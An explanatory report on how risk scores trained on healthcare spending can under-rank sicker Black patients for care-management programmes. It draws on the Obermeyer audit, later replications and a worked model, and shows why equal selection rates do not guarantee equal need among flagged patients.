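# Whether flagging groups at equal rates closes gaps in health need when the risk model was trained on a biased label

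## How patients are flagged for extra care, and which gaps can be measured

High-risk care management is extra, co-ordinated care that US health systems and insurers offer to a small share of their patients, usually people with several chronic illnesses or repeated hospital stays. Software often selects the candidates by giving each patient a risk score and flagging those above a cut-off, such as the top 3% or the top 10%. Many of the models behind these scores predict spending, but health systems spend less on some groups than on others who are just as ill, so ranking by predicted spending can miss sick people who have poorer access to care. Researchers have responded with methods that bring the groups' flagging rates closer together, but equal rates do not guarantee that the flagged patients in each group are equally sick.

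### What the programmes offer and why places are scarce

*Managing high-risk patients* (Kodner, 2015) describes a programme that Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston started in 2006 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. Each enrolled patient had a nurse case manager, based in the patient's own primary care practice, who assessed the patient, wrote a care plan with the doctor, explained medicines, reminded the patient about appointments and arranged transport. The nurse got an email and a pager message whenever the patient went to an emergency department or was admitted from there to hospital. The nurses could also call on a pharmacist and a mental health team. *Caring for High-Need, High-Cost Patients* (Hong, Siegel and Ferris, 2014) compared 18 programmes and described similar work across them, aimed at catching a worsening illness before it leads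 to an avoidable emergency visit or hospital stay.

This care takes staff time, which limits the number of places. At Massachusetts General, 12 case managers each looked after about 180 to 220 patients, or roughly 2,200 to 2,600 in total. The practices had 15,230 Medicare patients, of whom 2,619 met the entry criteria. In Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, the usual target is about 3% to 5% of enrollees, according to *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026).

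Health spending is concentrated in a similarly small share of people. According to *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026) from KFF, a health policy organisation, 5% of the US population accounted for nearly half of all health spending in 2023, at an average of $72,918 each. The figure comes from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a federal survey of what households use and spend on care. AHRQ, the federal agency that runs the survey, found that the top 1% of spenders accounted for 21.7% of spending in 2022 and the bottom half for less than 3%. A programme meant to pay for itself by preventing hospital stays therefore has reason to focus on people with the highest spending.

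### From last year's records to a list of names

The process starts with claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to an insurer. *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance* (Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg, 2016), a primer for actuaries, lists the usual inputs to a risk score: diagnosis codes, prescriptions, age and sex, and in some models medical procedures or the previous year's costs. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results would add detail about how severe an illness is, but health plans typically do not receive them.

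The developer then chooses a label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. With spending as the label, the developer needs two consecutive years of data on the same people. Records from 2014, say, go in as inputs, and the developer adjusts the model's weights until its output comes as close as possible to what each person cost in 2015. The simplest version is a linear regression:

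score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as 1 for a diabetes diagnosis and 0 for none, and each b is the weight the model gives it. Actuaries usually divide spending by its average first, so a score of 1.0 means average cost and a score of 0.1 means a tenth of it. The fitted model then uses current patients' records from last year to forecast their spending in the coming year.

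These forecasts are rough. In a 2007 comparison that Hileman and colleagues cite, forward-looking models explained between 12.9% and 21.3% of the variation in people's spending. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) tested newer products on a sample of one million insured people. For the costliest 2%, the models that used only diagnoses forecast less than a third of the actual cost. The people with the highest scores therefore only partly overlap with next year's highest spenders.

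The last step is to rank patients and apply a cut-off, which varies between programmes. The large academic hospital studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. According to *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid*, the insurer UnitedHealthcare ran a Medicaid programme in 15 states for patients who had been in the top 5% of spending the year before and had a risk score suggesting they would stay there. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* describes a Medicare programme that used hospital admission or death as the label instead of spending, and looked for patients whose risk over six months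 was above 13%.

Being flagged does not automatically give a patient a place in a programme. In that Medicare programme, nurses or social workers screened flagged patients with an assessment tool and also took referrals from doctors. Hong and colleagues thought combining software with clinical judgement was the most reliable approach, because claims data can miss patients whose difficulties are social, while doctors tend to refer patients they find hard to manage, who may not be those at highest risk.

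The procedure assumes, as Obermeyer and colleagues state, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme. This assumption turns a hard question about the effect of care into an ordinary forecasting problem, but it can fail. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, whose predicted costs are very high but for whom a care manager can do little until much later in the recovery.

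### Why spending became the usual label

Spending has practical advantages over measures of illness. Insurers already record it for every member to pay the bills, and it puts a broken hip and a failing kidney on the same scale. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. They call predicting cost reasonable in itself, since the programmes exist partly to reduce costs and the patients with the largest future bills could plausibly gain the most.

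The industry's own tests reinforced the focus on spending. Hileman and Steele compared more than 40 models on how well they predicted spending. They also checked for systematic error within subgroups defined by medical condition, age and sex, cost range, generosity of insurance and region, but not race. Even with race included, this type of test could not show whether spending is a biased measure of health need, because it only compares predicted spending with actual spending.

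Spending can differ from need, which here means how sick a patient is and how much care the illness calls for. Researchers can't observe need directly, so they estimate it from measures such as the number of chronic conditions or blood test results. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, traced the difference between spending and need to two levels. Individual patients may be unable to afford or reach care, and whole patient populations may have thin insurance or receive too little treatment, so spending can be low even when patients are sick.

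Label bias occurs when the label departs from need by different amounts in different groups. If spending understated everyone's need in the same proportion, the ranking would not change and the same patients would be flagged. For models that predict cost, the spending shortfall measures this bias as how much less is spent on one group than on another at the same level of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found such a shortfall for Black patients at the hospital they studied.

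*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) showed the same mechanism with diabetes, for which a better label was available. A US national health survey asks people whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also tests their blood. The researchers trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone and compared its predictions with a label that combined diagnosis and blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Its inputs included race and ethnicity, so omitting them did not cause the error. A plausible reason is that people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses.

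### The gaps, defined

Take two groups, A and B, where B has poorer access to care, and flag every patient whose score is at or above a cut-off t. Five quantities describe the result:

- Selection rate of a group = its flagged patients ÷ all its patients
- Selection gap = selection rate of B − selection rate of A
- Need gap among the flagged = average need of B's flagged patients − average need of A's flagged patients
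- Need gap at the cut-off = average need of B's patients who score t − average need of A's patients who score t
- Coverage of a group = its flagged high-need patients ÷ all its high-need patients

Some papers call the selection gap the group representation disparity. A gap of zero is selection parity, also called demographic parity in the fairness literature. Few patients score exactly t, so analysts compare those in a narrow band around it. Measuring coverage requires deciding what counts as high need, and the result can depend on that choice.

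Calibration is a further check. A score is calibrated when, within each group, it matches the average outcome of the people with that score. The check is easy to misread because its result depends on which outcome is used. A score can be calibrated for spending, so that patients from A and B with the same score go on to cost the same on average, but badly miscalibrated for illness. A need gap at the cut-off is a failure of calibration for illness at the score used to decide who qualifies.

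An invented example shows how the measures can differ. Ten patients compete for four places. Need is the number of active chronic conditions. The health system spends $3,000 a year per condition on patients in group A and $2,000 on patients in group B, so the spending shortfall is $1,000 per condition. The model predicts every patient's spending exactly.

| Patient | Conditions | Predicted spending | Flagged |
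|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | $15,000 | Yes |
| A2 | 4 | $12,000 | Yes |
| A3 | 2 | $6,000 | No |
| A4 | 1 | $3,000 | No |
| A5 | 0 | $0 | No |
| B1 | 8 | $16,000 | Yes |
| B2 | 6 | $12,000 | Yes |
| B3 | 5 | $10,000 | No |
| B4 | 2 | $4,000 | No |
| B5 | 1 | $2,000 | No |

The four highest forecasts belong to two patients from each group, so both selection rates are 40% and the selection gap is zero. The flagged patients have an average of 4.5 conditions in group A and 7 in group B, a need gap of 2.5 conditions. At the $12,000 cut-off, A2 qualifies with four conditions and B2 with six, a need gap of 2. If high need means five or more conditions, coverage is 100% in group A (one patient of one) and 67% in group B (two of three). B3 is not flagged despite having five conditions, while A2 is flagged with four. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for spending throughout, so an auditor who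 looked only at selection rates and spending would find nothing wrong.

Suppose the system ranked the same people by number of conditions instead. The four places would go to B1, B2, B3 and A1, for selection rates of 20% in group A and 60% in group B. Selection parity would not hold, because group B is sicker and ranking by need selects more people from it. The need gap at the cut-off would be zero, since A1 and B3 both qualify with five conditions. The flagged patients from group B would still be sicker on average, by 1.3 conditions, because B1 and B2 are far above the cut-off. A need gap among flagged patients is therefore weaker evidence of a biased score than a need gap at the cut-off, because some of it can come from real differences in how illness is distributed within the groups.

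The same logic applies when a programme enforces equal rates through separate cut-offs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worked this out for diabetes screening, assuming that people benefit from screening if their risk of having the disease is above 1.5%. In their data, 76% of White patients and 93% of Asian patients were above that level. To screen 85% of each group, a programme would have to lower the cut-off to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. It would then screen White patients whose expected benefit is negative, while missing Asian patients who stand to gain. The equal rates create this gap in need at the cut-off even without label bias.

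### Three questions that are easy to run together

A claim that a method has reduced bias in a risk model can mean that it flags the groups equally often, that the flagged patients from each group are equally sick, or that the groups' health in the population is converging. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), a study of spending predictions for Black and white Americans, addresses the first two separately, reporting how often each race entered the high-risk group and how the races compared on measures of sickness.

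How often a model flags each group, and how sick the flagged patients are, depend on the score, the cut-off and the people it ranks. An analyst can work out both before a single nurse has picked up the telephone. Convergence in the groups' health also depends on the care that follows. If need is measurable as an average over everyone in a group, the arithmetic is short:

new gap = old gap − (selection rate of B × gain in B − selection rate of A × gain in A)

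The gain is the average fall in need per flagged patient, counting anyone who never enrols as zero. In the ten-patient example, group A averages 2.4 conditions and group B 4.4, a gap of 2. If 40% of each group is flagged and care brings one condition under control for every flagged patient, both averages fall by 0.4 and the gap is still 2. To narrow it, the programme must reach a larger share of group B than of group A, or do more for each patient it reaches in group B.

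A programme that flags 5% of a group and controls one condition for each person flagged lowers the group's average number of uncontrolled conditions by only 0.05. Real programmes may not achieve even that much. Sheth and colleagues note that randomised trials of care management have found results ranging from substantial drops in emergency visits and hospital stays to no effect.

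## How a spending label hides illness in patients with less access to care

Researchers can rarely check whether a commercial risk score tracks need, because vendors keep their models and training data private. Obermeyer and colleagues could check one of the most widely sold scores in the United States at a large academic hospital that used it. They had each patient's score, the insurance claims that went into it, the label the vendor had chosen, and the hospital's medical records for the year the score was meant to forecast. They could therefore compare the later costs and illness of patients with the same score.

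### The patients and the score

The audit covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts put the hospital at financial risk for the cost of their care. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and reported no other race or ethnicity. The analysis counted each patient once per calendar year, which gave 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Everyone had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

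The Black patients were on average almost three years younger than the White patients but considerably sicker. They had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.20 for the White patients, and 7% had kidney failure, compared with 3%. They went to an emergency department nearly twice as often but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94.

The vendor's model used age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medicines and detailed costs from the previous year's claims. The vendor deliberately left race out. The label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital set its cut-off for automatic identification at the 97th percentile of the score.

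### Equal spending, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested calibration, which they wrote as

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here E is an average, R is the risk score, W and B stand for White and Black patients, and Y is an outcome in the year being forecast. The researchers ran the test first with measures of illness as Y, then with spending.

| Outcome in the forecast year | Black patients | White patients |
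|---|---|---|
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to calibrated for spending. Black patients cost about 3% more than White patients at the median score and about 4% more in the top 5%, so the score slightly underestimated their spending, if anything. It was poorly calibrated for illness. Black patients at the cut-off had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, a need gap of one condition.

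A count of conditions depends on what doctors diagnose and record, so Obermeyer and colleagues also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results. The laboratory tests included HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over roughly the previous three months; creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; and hematocrit, which falls in anaemia. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers estimated that these gaps correspond to differences in the risk of death of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

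The care management programme could have distorted this comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled, because their results would then have reflected the programme as well as their underlying need. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind within the year.

These measures probably understate the gap in illness, because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health, and the hospital's figures for outpatient visits fit this pattern. Laboratory results are also incomplete, because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test.

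Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argued in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. This score would have passed the usual accuracy checks because they use the same label.

### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Among patients at the hospital with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients, a gap equal to nearly a quarter of average spending on White patients. Averages that don't account for illness hide this gap, because they show higher spending on Black patients ($8,442 a year) than on White patients ($7,540).

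An earlier conference abstract of the work, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), attributed Black patients' average spending to two opposing effects. Their greater illness raised it, and lower spending at each level of illness reduced it. Based on the published figures, greater illness added roughly $2,700 a year and lower spending at each level of illness removed $1,801, leaving the $902 difference in the averages.

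The health system tends to spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. A model that predicts spending accurately reproduces this gap, so a Black patient must usually be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

Part of the $1,801 shortfall comes from differences in the kinds of illness each group had. Holding constant the specific conditions, instead of their number, reduces it to $1,144. So about a third of the original shortfall reflects a mix of conditions that costs less to treat, and a sceptic could say that this mix may also call for less care. The other two thirds is a difference in spending between patients with the same diagnoses.

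Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. One would expect this pattern if they were getting less planned care and more treatment after their illness had become severe, but the audit did not test that explanation directly.

Obermeyer and colleagues proposed two broad causes, based on earlier research. The first is poverty, which makes care harder to get even for people with insurance. Patients may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when a symptom needs attention. Because race and income are correlated in the United States, these obstacles affect Black patients more often.

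Race also affects how patients and the health system deal with each other. In a trial in Oakland, California, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and some trace this to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also documented that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for example in how much pain they think a patient can tolerate.

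The audit could not determine how much each cause contributed at this hospital. Knowing this matters for improving access to care, but it does not affect the ranking, because a model trained on spending reproduces the shortfall in its scores whatever the cause.

### Leaving race out did not remove the bias

The vendor had already excluded race from the model, but this did not help because the bias was in the label. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and other researchers later advised developers to focus on what a model predicts. In a passage that *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) discusses, they argued that a model with a biased target stays biased whatever inputs it uses, and that including race may improve accuracy when the target is right.

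Adding race to a spending model could even make the ranking worse. When a Black patient and a White patient have the same chronic conditions on record, the Black patient can be expected to cost less because of the shortfall. A model that included race could therefore improve its spending forecast by giving the Black patient a lower score.

The choice of inputs can still change how much the label's bias affects the ranking. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) showed this in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data. Obermeyer and colleagues had released this version to protect patients' privacy, and it imitates the statistical patterns of the real records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict the next year's spending. One used 150 inputs, including current health, past spending, age, sex and race.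 The other used 128 inputs, all measuring current health.

The researchers ranked patients by each model's scores and simulated enrolling the highest-scoring patients in programmes of various sizes. They then counted how many of those patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the model with fewer inputs selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

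Their mathematical result explains when this happens. If, among patients alike on all other inputs, an extra input goes with higher spending but less illness, or the reverse, a model trained on spending will usually predict illness better without it. More information would help if the label differed from need only by random error unrelated to the inputs. Developers can check how an input relates to spending in ordinary claims data, but checking how it relates to illness requires a measure of need, which is usually missing.

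### The simulated swap

To estimate how many places the bias cost Black patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list with no difference in illness between Black and White patients at the cut-off. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a cut-off, such as the 97th percentile, and list everyone above it.
2. Compare a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it.
3. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, give that patient the White patient's place.
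4. Repeat until the White patient who would lose a place and the Black patient who would gain it are equally sick.

The number of places stays the same throughout. In the invented example of ten patients competing for four places, A2 has four conditions and a place, while B3 has five conditions and no place, so B3 replaces A2. The procedure then stops because the next patient in line to lose a place, A1, has five conditions, and the next in line to gain one, B4, has two. Group B now has three of the four places instead of two. Ranking the patients by number of conditions would give the same list.

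At the hospital, the swap raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%, and it raised the Black share at every cut-off above the 50th percentile. In KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals*, Obermeyer said the score let healthier White patients cut in line ahead of sicker Black patients.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, an undated set of slides by Mullainathan, a co-author of the audit, gives a rise from 17.7% to 36.1% for what appears to be the same exercise. The early conference abstract reported only that the rate would more than double.

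The 46.5% figure is also probably a high estimate of what a real programme could achieve, because the swap used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the forecast year, which nobody knows when the list is drawn up. The audit's own model of chronic conditions, which used the previous year's records, produced a highest-risk group that was 26.7% Black.

The exchange also never gives a healthier Black patient's place to a sicker White patient who missed the cut-off. Any imperfect forecast will put some healthier patients above the cut-off and some sicker patients below it. If the procedure compares individual patients, as the published description suggests, part of the increase could therefore come from ordinary forecasting error and would appear even with an unbiased score. The difference of one chronic condition at the cut-off avoids this problem because it compares averages for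 Black and White patients with the same score.

### Black patients were already flagged more often

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile but only 11.9% of all patient-years, so the score already flagged them at a higher rate than White patients. The two rates follow from the published figures. With 3% of everyone above the cut-off:

- Selection rate of Black patients = 3% × 17.7 ÷ 11.9 ≈ 4.5%
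- Selection rate of White patients = 3% × 82.3 ÷ 88.1 ≈ 2.8%

The score therefore flagged Black patients more often, by about 1.7 percentage points. An auditor who checked only whether it flagged them less often would have found no cause for concern.

Flagging groups at equal rates would have moved places in the wrong direction. The table below compares three rules for allocating 3,000 places across 100,000 patient-years, using the audit's proportions.

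| Rule | Black patients flagged | Black selection rate | White selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's score | 531 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Selection parity | 357 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Simulated swap | 1,395 | 11.7% | 1.8% |

Flagging Black and White patients at equal rates would move 174 places from Black patients to White patients, about a third of the places Black patients had under the biased score. Yet the Black patients near the cut-off were already sicker than the White patients there.

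Checking whether each group was flagged in proportion to its average illness would also have missed the problem. Black patients had about 1.6 times as many chronic conditions as White patients on average, and the score flagged them about 1.6 times as often. Yet Black patients still needed an extra condition to reach the same score. Average illness is a poor guide here because the programme takes only the top 3%, and a moderate difference between two groups' averages can go with a much larger difference in how many people in each group are very sick.

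### Later tests of the finding

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the vendor, which carried out the first replication on its national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The vendor found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This total covers the whole dataset, so it does not give the gap per patient at the cut-off, but the replication confirmed that the problem went beyond one hospital. The vendor then began working with the researchers on a different label.

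Outside the company, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* reported that spending models trained on a national survey inherited a similar bias.

The score was Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product, according to Government Technology. On 25 October 2019, the day the audit appeared in *Science*, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the company's chief executive. They asked UnitedHealth to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company welcomed the researchers' confirmation that its model was "highly predictive of cost". The audit had also found that the model predicted cost well.

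The most substantial contrary evidence comes from Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells competing risk models. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two of the firm's spending models on Medicare claims. They used 2016 claims to score 135,247 Black people and equally large samples of White people with a similar spread of ages, then counted the chronic conditions recorded in 2017.

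In the top 3% of scores, the average number of conditions differed between Black and White people by 1% or less for both models and all three random samples of White people. With one model and one sample, for example, the averages were 21.5 conditions for Black people and 21.7 for White people. These counts are much higher than the audit's because they include every chronic condition coded in the claims.

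Rode and Leida suggested that their models avoided the bias because the models did not use past spending and made little use of procedure codes. The later experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues supports the idea that such choices can help.

Their figures also suggest a simpler reason, which is that this Medicare sample shows no sign of a spending shortfall for Black people. In 2017 they had 0.5% more recorded conditions than White people but about 7% higher spending, $978 a month against $915. At the audited hospital, Black patients had much lower spending than White patients with the same number of conditions. Without such a shortfall, there is no reason to expect a spending label to rank Black patients too low. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the harm from a spending label depends on the population and has to be measured in each one.

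The Milliman test could also have missed a real gap in illness. Rode and Leida had no blood pressure readings or laboratory results, and they acknowledged that their analysis could not capture conditions no doctor had recorded. If such conditions are more common among Black people, claims would understate their illness.

*Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events* (Hilltop Institute, 2024) found no meaningful bias by race or sex in a model that predicts avoidable hospital events, rather than spending, for Medicare patients. The result fits the view that the spending label caused the problem in the audit, but the patients also differed from those in the audit, so the label may not be the only explanation.

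Another audit, *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, examined a model at the University of California, Davis, that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. It compared predicted and actual events across groups defined by race and ethnicity, gender and location. Because this comparison tests the model against its own label, it can find groups whose hospital use the model underestimates, but it cannot show whether patients with the same score are equally ill.

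There is little independent evidence on care management scores. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), an AHRQ review, screened 11,500 citations and found 17 eligible studies of how algorithms affect these disparities. Only one, the 2019 audit, concerned high-risk care management. Tipton and colleagues rated its risk of bias as moderate and cautioned that studies of this type model what an algorithm would recommend, which may differ from what happens once clinicians use it.

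The audit's detailed results come from one hospital and from records more than ten years old. Every patient had insurance and a primary care doctor, so the figures leave out people who lack either one, whose spending may understate their need by even more. The main comparison involved two racial groups. Obermeyer and colleagues put data on other patients, including Hispanic patients, in a supplement, and their method of classifying race did not allow them to study people with more than one racial or ethnic identity. The original records are private, so outside researchers can rerun the analysis only on the synthetic data.

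## Why equal selection rates can leave unequal need: a worked model

At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues audited, the biased score flagged Black patients more often than White patients, so flagging both groups at equal rates would have taken places from Black patients. They would have gained places only if the score had flagged them less often than White patients. A model with two numbers, one for how much sicker a group is and one for how far spending understates its need, shows when a group gains or loses places under equal flagging and how much of the need gap remains.

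### The set-up

Group A has 80% of the patients and group B has 20%. Need is a single number, and in each group it follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with the same spread. The unit of need is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and the average in group A is zero. A patient with a need of 1 is therefore sicker than about 84% of group A. Group B is sicker on average by m:

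Need in A ~ Normal(0, 1)

Need in B ~ Normal(m, 1)

Spending rises with need in both groups, but the health system spends less on patients in B. To put spending on the same scale as need, give each patient the need at which someone in group A would cost the same. A patient in B with need n then costs as much as a patient in A with need n − d, where d is the spending shortfall. Suppose also that the risk score forecasts spending without error:

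Score in A = need

Score in B = need − d

Within each group, a sicker patient always scores higher than a healthier one. The score can misrank two patients only when one is in A and the other is in B.

### What each rule leaves at the cut-off

Suppose a programme flags everyone with a score of t or more. At the cut-off score of t, a patient in A has a need of t and a patient in B has a need of t + d. The gap in need at this score is d, regardless of m or how many patients the programme can take.

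Selection parity takes the same share of each group. If that share is 10%, it takes the top tenth of each bell curve, which begins about 1.28 above the group's average. Call that distance z. The least sick flagged patient in A has a need of z, and the least sick flagged patient in B has a need of m + z:

Need gap at the cut-off = (m + z) − z = m

The shortfall d drops out because it lowers every score in B by the same amount, so the tenth of B with the highest scores is also the sickest tenth. Parity removes the biased comparison between the groups by not comparing them at all, so it can't account for a real difference in illness either. The flagged patients in B are as far above B's average as the flagged patients in A are above A's, so the gap in average need between the two flagged groups is also m.

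Moving from one cut-off to parity thus replaces a gap of d with a gap of m. Parity closes the gap only if m is zero. It narrows the gap if m lies between zero and d, and widens it if m is larger than d. (If B were the healthier group, m would be negative, and patients in A would have to be sicker to qualify.)

We can tell which case applies by comparing how often one cut-off flags each group. Scores in B average m − d, so the cut-off flags B less often than A when m is smaller than d, and more often when m is larger. Parity helps B at the cut-off if the score flagged B less often than A before, and hurts B if it flagged B more often.

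### Two examples with a tenth of patients flagged

To get actual selection rates, find the cut-off t at which the two groups' flagged patients add up to 10% of everyone:

0.8 × P(Z ≥ t) + 0.2 × P(Z ≥ t − (m − d)) = 0.10

Z is a standard normal variable, and P(Z ≥ t) is the share of a bell curve above t. In the large-shortfall example, where m is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the cut-off is about 1.25 and flags 10.6% of A and 7.4% of B. In the small-shortfall example, where m is 0.5 and d is 0.3, the cut-off is about 1.33 and flags 9.2% of A and 13.0% of B. The table adds parity and a third rule, a single cut-off on true need, which no real programme could apply. For coverage, high need means being among the sickest 10% of the whole population. Coverage of A is 100% in every row.

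| Example | Rule | A flagged | B flagged | Need gap at cut-off | Need gap among flagged | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shortfall | One cut-off on spending | 10.6% | 7.4% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 51% |
| Large shortfall | Selection parity | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 68% |
| Large shortfall | One cut-off on need | 8.8% | 14.7% | 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Small shortfall | One cut-off on spending | 9.2% | 13.0% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 72% |
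| Small shortfall | Selection parity | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Small shortfall | One cut-off on need | 8.0% | 18.2% | 0 | 0.09 | 100% |

Parity helps when the shortfall is large. Among 100,000 patients, it raises the number flagged in B from about 1,480 to 2,000, a little over a third of the way to the roughly 2,930 that ranking by need would flag. With the small shortfall, ranking by spending flags about 2,600 patients in B, roughly 1,000 too few, and parity removes another 600. The hospital's score resembles the small-shortfall case.

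Yeom and Tschantz (2018) proved in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* that if two groups truly differ in the share of members who belong in the selected category, any rule that selects both at equal rates has an error rate, averaged over the groups, of at least half that difference. In the large-shortfall example, 8.8% of A and 14.7% of B are high-need, meaning among the sickest tenth of patients. The difference is 5.8 points before rounding, so parity must get at least 2.9% of decisions wrong. It reaches that minimum by wrongly flagging 1.2% of A and missing 4.7% of B who are high-need.

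### Spending data reveal only the difference between m and d

Parity is the right rule when m is zero. Yeom and Tschantz use the name "We're All Equal" for the assumption that the groups do not differ in the quantity that matters, so any difference in the records comes from biased recording. They borrow the name from Friedler and colleagues, along with "What You See Is What You Get" for the opposite assumption, that the records are accurate.

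They also define a range of intermediate positions, in which some share of the recorded difference is real. Neither example fits this range, which runs from none of the recorded difference being real to all of it, because a spending shortfall can hide a real difference. In the small-shortfall example, B is 0.5 sicker, but its spending is only 0.2 higher on the need scale. In the large-shortfall example, B is 0.3 sicker, but its spending is 0.2 lower.

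An analyst with only spending records can't tell which assumption is true. The scores in B average m − d, and many pairs of m and d give the same average. A shortfall of 0.2 with no difference in need produces the same scores as the large-shortfall example, so the same patients are flagged and the selection rates are still 10.6% and 7.4%. Parity would remove the need gap in this case, but it leaves a gap of 0.3 in the large-shortfall example. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs a measure of illness that isn't based on spending.

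Records can occasionally rule out equal need. *How to be fair?* (2024) derives conditions that data must meet if the groups' true rates were equal and biased labelling distorted the recorded rates. Of two example datasets, one was unlikely to have arisen that way, while the other could have. Meeting the conditions shows only that equal need is possible.

Testing a score against its own label does not help with this, because, as Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn, this masks label bias. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which adding more members of a disadvantaged group to the training data could make predictions worse for that group when its labels were biased.

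Exact equality of need is also unlikely. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, no rule that makes the best decision for each patient also satisfies parity. The theorem covers decisions without a limit on places, such as screening for diabetes. In the worked model, exact equality likewise requires m to be exactly zero.

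### Averages above a cut-off can differ without bias

In the table's large-shortfall example, ranking by true need leaves a need gap of 0.05 among flagged patients, even though the same cut-off of about 1.35 applies to both groups. Flagged patients average 1.81 in A and 1.87 in B. B's average is higher because its bell curve sits further to the right, so a larger share of its flagged patients are far above the cut-off.

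Economists and statisticians call this infra-marginality. Marginal patients, who only just qualify, show what standard each group has to meet. An average over everyone flagged also includes infra-marginal patients, who would have qualified under a stricter standard, and how sick they are depends on the shape of each group's distribution.

The idea comes from research on discrimination in lending and policing. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares the outcomes of decisions instead of their frequency. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than White borrowers, the lender has probably set a higher bar for Black applicants. The equivalent sign in care management is that flagged patients from one group are sicker than those from another.

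Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give a simple example of how an outcome test can mislead in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police who search everyone with at least a 10% chance apply the same standard to both groups, but they find contraband in 75% of their searches of White drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. An outcome test, which compares these success rates, would wrongly suggest discrimination against Black drivers.

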